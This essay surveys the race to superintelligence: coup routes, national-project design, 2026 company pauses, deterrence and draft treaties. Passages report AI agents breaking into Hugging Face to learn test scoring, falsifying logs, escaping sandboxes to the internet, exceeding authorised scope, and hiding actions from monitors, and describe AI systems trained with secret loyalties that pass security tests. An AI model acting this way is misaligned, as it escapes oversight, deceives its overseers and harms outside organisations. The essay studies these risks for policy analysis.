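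The paper describes three routes to a coup. In the most visible one, a head of government or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only them, until nobody is left whose refusal would matter.

Another route is through secret loyalties. Someone inside an AI company trains a system to serve that person while appearing to serve the customer. The system passes the army's security tests, and the army installs it in robots that later turn on the government. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass on the hidden loyalty.

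In the third route, a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They need no robot army or hidden instruction at first, because they gain influence step by step until they are strong enough to take over. A race makes this route easier, because keeping the best systems secret from China also means keeping them secret from most Americans.

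Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and give several groups access to the most advanced models. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy systems for critical functions from several independent suppliers.

Buying from several suppliers lowers the risk of a coup only if no single supplier's machines could seize power alone. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5% chance of selling a disloyal system. If a coup needs all three systems, the risk falls from 5% with one supplier to about one in 8,000. If any one supplier's machines could seize power alone, the risk rises to about 14%.

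Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, just as people may want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. This would make a coup harder, but it conflicts with keeping the machine under control. A machine that can refuse a president's unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one that it mistakes for unlawful, including an order to shut down. One way to reduce the conflict is to let the machine refuse to act but never resist correction. Someone would still have to write the principles, and that person could become the most powerful official in the country.

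### One national project or several?

The Commission's Manhattan Project analogy suggests a single national effort. Aschenbrenner also expects the state to become heavily involved. He calls superintelligence America's "most important national defense project", according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

A single project would end the race between American companies. One reason to want this is that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms spend a larger share of their resources on speed when there are more of them. A government could also pause one project more easily than five competing companies, which would be useful if it reached an agreement with China.

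A single project could also be easier to guard than several companies. If four companies each have a 10% chance of losing their best system to spies, and the chances are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. A single project could have a 20% chance of theft, twice that of any one company, and a theft would still be less likely than with four companies.

Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme centralisation would make a project easier to destroy in one attack, and that intense surveillance could drive away talented researchers. A national project would also be a clear signal to rivals. China might believe that several companies selling software only want profits, but it could hardly believe that of a secret military programme to reach superintelligence first.

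The strongest reason to keep several projects is to guard against a coup. If three companies have systems of similar ability, each can help expose or resist a plot that uses another's system. With only one project, Congress and the courts might have no comparable system for checking what its leaders told them. This protection depends on the companies staying independent of one another and of the president, who could pressure all three at once.

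A single project might provide some of the benefits of having several. It could give Congress, the courts and allied governments their own access to its best systems, and require several of these bodies to approve any major change in how it used those systems. This would allow more people to object, but it would also increase the risk of leaks.

Having several companies doesn't guarantee a balance between them either. If capability doubled every month, a company six months ahead of its competitors would have a system 64 times as capable as theirs. The country would then in effect have a single project, even though its government had never decided to create one.

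## Is such a race under way, and do the racers ever slow down?

The leading AI companies are racing each other, and the United States and China are competing over AI, but there is much less evidence that either state is racing to superintelligence in particular. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times, mostly for a few weeks and without waiting for anyone else, although a common argument for racing is that no competitor can slow down.

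### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The best evidence of a race between companies comes from their own employees. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, the use of AI systems to help build better ones. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes the letter because it later became evidence in an antitrust case.

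Much of this rivalry is ordinary business. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI advertised better slides and spreadsheets, and a higher score than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. A company can rush out such a product for commercial reasons, without fearing that a competitor will gain control of the world. But these companies also say they may build superintelligence, and Anthropic's policy on pausing depends on how far behind its competitors are. So at least part of their hurry is a race in the sense used here.

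There is also plenty of evidence that states compete over AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

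The third claim, that states are racing to superintelligence, is harder to judge because the Trump administration has called all AI "super intelligence", or "SI", since September 2026. In November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, spoke of "the SI race", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", both quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Trump had made the same claim about "AI" in September, as Rendall and colleagues record. Such remarks are good evidence that the American government wants to lead in AI, but poor evidence that it is trying to build a system far better than people at almost everything, because officials would now use the same term for any AI, including a customer-service chatbot.

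### What does Beijing want?

In its main policy documents, China says it wants to lead in AI and use it everywhere. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would have little reason to set targets for how widely people use AI by 2027.

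Some evidence suggests that China is racing too. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to both the development of general AI and its risks. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited the roadmap as a reason for the United States not to accept a moratorium alone, according to Roussel and colleagues. But the investment also pays for ordinary cloud computing, and the roadmap shows only that a Chinese company has the same ambition as American firms. It is weaker evidence of what the Chinese state intends.

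China specialists disagree about Beijing's aims. In RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Kyle Chan and colleagues describe state support for every layer of the industry, from chips to applications, as you would expect from a government that wanted a strong and independent AI economy. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University take China's longer-term ambition to build AGI more seriously. Their *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) describes a programme to put AI to work in a whole city's factories, commerce and administration, where it could learn from the real world. They see this as an alternative path to AGI. If they are right, China could still be interested in AGI even if it had few huge language models.

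China's purchases of American chips may be a sign that it expects a long competition rather than a short race. Bessent says there has been a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, because China is building its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind in making them. A government that thought the next two years would decide who ruled the world would probably buy every chip it could get, while one that expected a long competition might accept a slower start to avoid depending on its rival. This inference relies on Bessent's account of the orders being accurate, and he has an interest in saying that American restrictions work.

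The public evidence therefore seems to support Rendall and colleagues' view that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China could have a secret programme, but one large enough to win would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be difficult to hide.

### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues that no AI arms race is under way. Scholars use "arms race" for rivals who build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, and military spending on AI did not fit that definition. One estimate put American defence research on AI at about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget. He adds that AI is not a weapon and, like Ding and Dafoe, compares it to general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

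The budget figure is old, and military interest has grown since. Frudd reports that on 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The point about general-purpose technology holds up better, since most of the money for building the largest AI systems comes from companies that expect to sell products or services.

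Scharre still feared that armies that thought they were in a race would skip testing and field unreliable systems, and that faster weapons would leave people less able to control a war or end it. His objection is a good reason to drop the word "arms", but the danger remains as long as each side hurries for fear of the other.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that describing AI as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Politicians who think in terms of winners and losers find it harder to discuss shared dangers, and a rival who hears that a race has begun may join it out of fear. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted governments and researchers to describe AI as a shared undertaking instead, with cooperation on safety as an obvious place to start.

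How much talk of victory matters depends on the game. Suppose the two states are in the trust dilemma with payoffs from 1 to 4, and China thinks the United States is 60% likely to hold back. Restraint is then worth 2.8 to China and racing 2.6, so it holds back. If American speeches about victory lower its estimate to 40%, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so it races, even though no machine has improved and neither state's aims have changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the same speeches would make no difference, because China would race anyway.

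American officials have reasons to talk this way that are unrelated to persuading China. A politician can use the race to argue for a larger budget, and a company can use it to argue against regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who asked in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Chinese officials hear these arguments too. Calling every AI product "super intelligence" may make matters worse if Chinese planners take the term literally.

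### Forty-three imaginary races

Role-playing games offer some evidence of how people behave once they believe the race is real. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies, decide what to research and whom to trust, and see how the world changes as AI improves. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues report on 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

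In these games, races destabilised the imaginary world, and good outcomes usually required players to cooperate despite strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Companies' interests often diverged from those of their governments. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and a sudden crisis could change the direction of a game. Katzke and Futerman cited these games as evidence that laggards may go to war.

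The games are useful for finding problems that a planner might miss, such as an agreement that fails because nobody protected the laboratories from theft. They can't show how likely any of these outcomes is. The lessons come from the facilitators' experience of running the games, not from a controlled experiment. The designers built rapid AI progress into the rules, and players don't face the real consequences of their decisions, such as losing an election or a city.

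The frequent agreements in the game are still evidence that competitors will sometimes try to stop. If the designers had built their fear of races into the game, agreements would probably be rarer.

### The argument that nobody can stop

In February 2026 Anthropic seemed to confirm that idea when it removed a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

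This is close to the reasoning in the 2013 race model. The company also openly admits that it would base its level of caution on its rivals' progress.

Trump took the same view of the country as a whole. In late September, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

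According to a proposal that Fudan University summarises, a laboratory that stops while the others continue loses ground technically and commercially, and the dangerous systems still get built. The proposal therefore calls for the best-funded laboratories in several countries to stop together, under the same conditions, with some way to check that they have.

### What the companies did

Events then gave the companies strong reasons to stop. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an OpenAI test of cyberattack skills, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.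 They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to VOA, the agents also falsified logs to hide their actions.

OpenAI contained the agents once it knew, so this was a smaller failure than a lasting loss of control. But it did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in which its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

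OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. That pause ended 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Dario Amodei disclosed Anthropic's latest delay in an essay on 30 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

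| Company and month (2026) | What it stopped or held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Breaches during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
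| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor nearly two months later | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August.

The cancelled release shows how safety and self-interest can overlap. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. An agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, so a company would have some reason to hold it back even if it cared only about its customers.

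During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from some of the environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access for training and resumed on 1 October. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

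Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's November delay is harder to reconcile with the race argument, because no accident forced it. Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards than it had and a model more closely aligned with human values. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up part of the lost time. The company said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

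The February policy did not obviously require any of this. Anthropic slowed down even though it would be hard to say it had a comfortable lead, since OpenAI had just claimed a better score than Anthropic's best Fable model on one test.

### Did anyone gain from a rival's pause?

Each company paused unilaterally, on its own timetable, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. The model's escape explains the timing of OpenAI's September pause better than Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down does. That call came eight days before the pause, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had agreed with it.

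Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, according to Reuters. Anthropic must have trained the model before the pause, so the pause didn't cause the release, though it may have made the release more valuable. By November OpenAI was claiming to be ahead of Fable again, at least on the test it advertised.

It is less clear whether investors punish companies for slowing down. In late September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November the figure was $1.25 trillion, and the company had put off its stock-market listing until 2027. Investors may have been reacting to the pauses, to the accidents that caused them, or to something unrelated. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, but it published its own delay 11 days later, so the size of the sale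 is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

At the recent pace of progress, a short pause should do a company little harm. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a company that pauses for 11 days while an equal rival continues will then face a system that can do tasks about 6% longer than its own can. After six weeks, the difference is about 27%. A gap of that size might lose the company a contract, but it wouldn't give the rival control of the world. If task length doubled every month instead, the rival's system could do tasks about 1.3 times as long after 11 days and 2.6 times as long after six weeks. A company that finds it easy to stop for six weeks in 2026 might therefore find it much harder in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when stopping could matter most.

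An earlier delay lasted longer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the technology was safe. During that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and became famous. Anthropic lost the chance to be first, but four years later it was one of the two leading companies.

The companies have shown that they can slow down by stopping some of their work for weeks, especially after a frightening accident. They haven't shown that one of them could stop for a year while the others continued, and no company stopped all its research even for a day. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Some wanted to stop training new ones altogether, but neither company had agreed to that by early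 December.

### Slowing down together

A company that fears losing ground would prefer its rivals to slow down too. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk commented only "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed with Amodei.

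Six days later, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They argue that the essay and the replies formed an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Musk's three words hardly set out the terms of a deal, but the case exposes a real obstacle to joint restraint. Companies in a trust dilemma would all prefer such restraint, yet they might break competition law by agreeing to it.

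Competition law leaves room for cooperation on safety. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the American law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies may legally run joint safety tests and share information about threats. Two former competition officials, Álvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, say companies need no exemption for such work. But Vinson & Elkins places an agreement to slow innovation near the core of what the law forbids, because rivals would be agreeing to produce less.

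The government could fix this but has not yet. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and Legal 500 notes that it gives the companies no immunity from lawsuits. An Axios story in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported at the end of November that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks since Amodei's essay.

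By then the companies were asking for more restrictions. On 30 November Amodei called for laws that would require audits and risk assessments, let the government block dangerous training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

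David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He has a point about the cost, since an audit could ruin a start-up but would barely affect a company worth a trillion dollars. The objection is weaker against a rule that applies only to the largest models, and it doesn't explain why the companies delayed their own work before any such rule existed.

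### Washington and Beijing

After Xi's visit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, but it continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

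In November Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI always under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

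The next day Bessent announced the most specific result so far. He said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This is broader than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, though how much it rules out depends largely on what counts as "major". The agreement limits what the two states may delegate to machines but not how fast they may build them. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States had to stay ahead.

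The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the dispute over chips. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

The incident channel still needs its basic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).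 Speed will also be a problem, because a government can't report an incident until the company involved recognizes its own role. OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its own agents were probably behind it.

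## Would ending the race require a world authority of its own?

A body strong enough to stop every country from building superintelligence might itself be the single authority that opponents of the race fear. It would need to know what happens in data centres and laboratories everywhere and have some way to overrule a government that refused to stop.

Such a body would be a singleton only if it also controlled matters such as taxation and territory. An agency that could only close data centres would fall well short of that.

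People's proposals depend on which danger they fear most. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines:

- *Dominance*: the first owner of superintelligence will overpower everyone else.
- *Extinction*: people will lose control of superintelligence, which will probably kill them or permanently disempower them.
- *Replacement*: machines will take over much of people's work without overturning the balance of power.

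People who expect dominance mainly want to stop a rival from winning, while those who expect extinction want nobody to build superintelligence, including their own side. Those who expect only replacement have little reason to accept the sacrifices needed to stop anyone.

Letting the race continue could also produce a world authority, if the winner shut down every other AI programme. The choice may therefore be between an authority that governments design beforehand and one that the winner imposes.

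### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose restraining the race through deterrence rather than a world authority. They argue that states can already sabotage each other's AI projects, and would do so to stop a rival from dominating them or losing control of a superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. If every government expects its rivals to wreck a bid for dominance, none has much reason to make one.

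They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies read developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil a training run, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks hit a data centre or the power stations that supply it.
4. Missiles hit the same targets.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a government put its data centre underground to protect its project, construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it before it was finished. To keep a dispute from turning into a war, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They also want data centres built far from cities, and inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

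*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary by three RAND researchers, objects to using the threat of attack to stop a state from building superintelligence. The researchers argue that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious moment to attack, because progress consists of many small steps. A state that finished its superintelligence before the attack came might be able to prevent the attack, so the threat could encourage that state to hurry. Mazarr restates these objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

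AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a rival starts a project that really could give it dominance. Spies notice 90% of these projects but raise a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months. Over 1,000 months, they would raise about 9 true alarms and 50 false ones, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about 85% of the time.

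In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics by arguing that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and they propose stabilising measures to manage the impulse. This is a fair answer to people who dislike the threats, since a frightened government doesn't need a doctrine to attack, but it does less to solve the problem of detection unless the measures include good inspections. If inspectors cut false alarms in the example from 5% of months to 0.5%, nearly two thirds of alarms would be true. But rivals would have to let those inspectors into their data centres, so a strategy meant to work without a treaty would need much of what a treaty would contain.

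### Preparing to survive

Mazarr thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes attacking first its policy. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and make its infrastructure and society much harder to cripple. A state that could absorb an attack and still retaliate would have less reason to panic about a rival's progress.

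A second RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), has a similar aim. It also borrows from the Cold War and would deter conflict by making the systems that support American AI more resilient.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving slowly and unevenly. He expects it to improve some fields long before others, and he expects many discoveries to take years to test and manufacture, so no side could suddenly dominate. In that case, states could respond to each new danger as it appeared. But if he is wrong, a country with well-protected power stations could still be helpless against a rival's sudden lead.

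His plan also does little to prevent a loss of control, because both sides keep building more capable systems. Resilience could limit the damage from a minor accident but would offer less protection against a machine that can outwit the people running the defences.

Some kinds of resilience would also make a later agreement harder. Mazarr suggests, for example, hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that no enemy could destroy it, but inspectors would then have trouble finding it too.

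### A ban that rivals can check

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Armies want many of the dangerous capabilities it would forbid, and if neither side could check on the other, each would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

Katzke and Futerman think checking would be easier than this suggests. They draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise without exposing its military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find in related work that this balance is easiest to strike when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian version and neither is deeply embedded in the economy or the armed forces.

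AI in general fails both tests, since the same model can help a student or an army. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would pass them. The project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would depend on the system until it was finished. A government could also train its largest models in different buildings from those that run the army's AI, so inspectors would see few other secrets.

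The argument works well for a secret military compound in a desert, but less well for OpenAI or Anthropic, which train their most capable models to sell. The next commercial model might also be the dangerous one, and a satellite photograph can't show what a training run will produce. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

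*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty by a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. The treaty would treat any unauthorised AI development beyond fixed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to judge a developer's purpose. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

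The main limit is on the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

These limits would prohibit anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models.

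Owners would also have to keep any group of AI chips in a monitored building if it was equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full rated speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone with a smaller, unmonitored group could not cheat quickly.

### Why the ban reaches research

Limits on computing power would gradually stop working if people kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. A developer could then match the systems forbidden today without needing permission.

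The authorities could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They propose instead to ban research that leads towards more capable general AI, while allowing work on narrower systems such as self-driving cars.

This moves some of the surveillance from machines to people. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to make this practical. They concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary equipment, working on a different approach to AI, might escape notice.

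They describe restricting research as normally a bad idea. Their case for doing it anyway depends heavily on the threefold estimate, because if methods improved more slowly, a ban on large training runs could work on its own for longer. A sudden discovery would be worse than steady progress, since it could make the limits obsolete before anyone could change them.

### Two governments with a veto

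The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The Council can act only if all its members agree, and any member can veto the technical staff's decisions. Other countries may suggest amendments, but an amendment takes effect for everyone once the Council agrees on it.

Surprise inspections of suspicious sites also need the Council's unanimous approval. If the Council approves, a country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The draft would therefore let the United States block an inspection of an American site, and China block one in China. To check on the other, each would have to rely on its own spies, on the routine monitoring of known data centres, and on whistleblowers, to whom other countries would offer asylum.

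Enforcement starts with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, even in a country that never joined. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow the government, and must stop once the danger has passed.

A member can leave the agreement after a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. Even then, other countries could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. As an example of how hard it is to keep a country in a treaty it wants to leave, Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions.

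Under this treaty, most countries would have very little say over the most advanced AI. The United States could destroy a small state's data centre with a missile even if that state had never consented to the rules, and Americans would be among those judging the attack afterwards.

The two leading powers are in a different position. If China discovered a secret American project and the United States vetoed an inspection, China's last resort would be to sabotage the project. So between the United States and China, the treaty depends on much the same threat as MAIM, though it sets clearer limits and provides much better information about what each side is doing.

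The vetoes keep the Council from becoming a singleton, as long as its members sometimes disagree. If the two governments always agreed, they could tighten the limits and widen the list of forbidden research for the whole world. They wouldn't control other countries' taxes or borders, but their control over advanced computing might give them a good deal of influence over both.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous. Without an agreement, they expect between one and ten people to control the first obedient superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive if somebody is likely to build superintelligence soon. If it is fifty years away, the world might put up with decades of monitoring before it was needed.

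Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work with much less force. In a trust dilemma, the fear of restarting a dangerous race may be enough to keep governments in an agreement. This works for governments that agree about the danger, but not for one that thinks superintelligence would be safe and useful. Scher and colleagues' threats are meant for that kind of government.

### Building one machine together

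States could also stop racing by building superintelligence jointly. Good wanted the United Nations to control a single oracle, and the Baruch Plan would have put dangerous atomic work under an international body. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI while its members enforced a moratorium everywhere else.

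Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in an American one. Yet their *Superintelligence Strategy* ends by describing a similar project, in which several states could supervise a slow intelligence explosion and share its benefits once relations between the great powers had improved. Scher and colleagues also list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban they propose.

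A joint project would give its members less reason to race, because each would share in the result. But unlike an inspectorate, which can forbid a superintelligence, the project would build and own the machine that everybody feared. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, whoever directed the project could rule the world, and the project's constitution would matter more than any existing government's.

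The members could require unanimous consent for each step forward and let any one of them halt the work. These rules would protect them while the machine was being built, but less so once it worked, because the staff or the country hosting the computers might seize it. The members' votes would make no difference if the machine stopped obeying.

The members of a joint project would also have to agree on how much danger to accept. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Scientists could calculate that risk, but nobody knows how to calculate the risk from superintelligence. A member that put the danger at 10% might block the project for years, and one that put it at 0.1% might lose patience and leave to build superintelligence alone. The other members would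 then need some way to stop it, so a joint project would need most of the same enforcement as a ban.

### Would one authority be better than many powers?

Bostrom gives several reasons to want a singleton, provided it is a good one. It could end arms races, which waste resources even when they don't lead to war. It could also stop competitors from using up the resources of space in a rush to colonise it, and restrain competition that favours ruthless people or machines.

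He adds that a singleton created in advance might distribute the benefits of a new technology more fairly than one formed by whoever got the technology first. This is a good reason to prefer a negotiated authority to a conqueror, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a world of many powers, since a conqueror may never emerge there.

Bostrom developed the case further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been useful or mixed in their effects, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials in a kitchen, for example, cities might not have survived the twentieth century.

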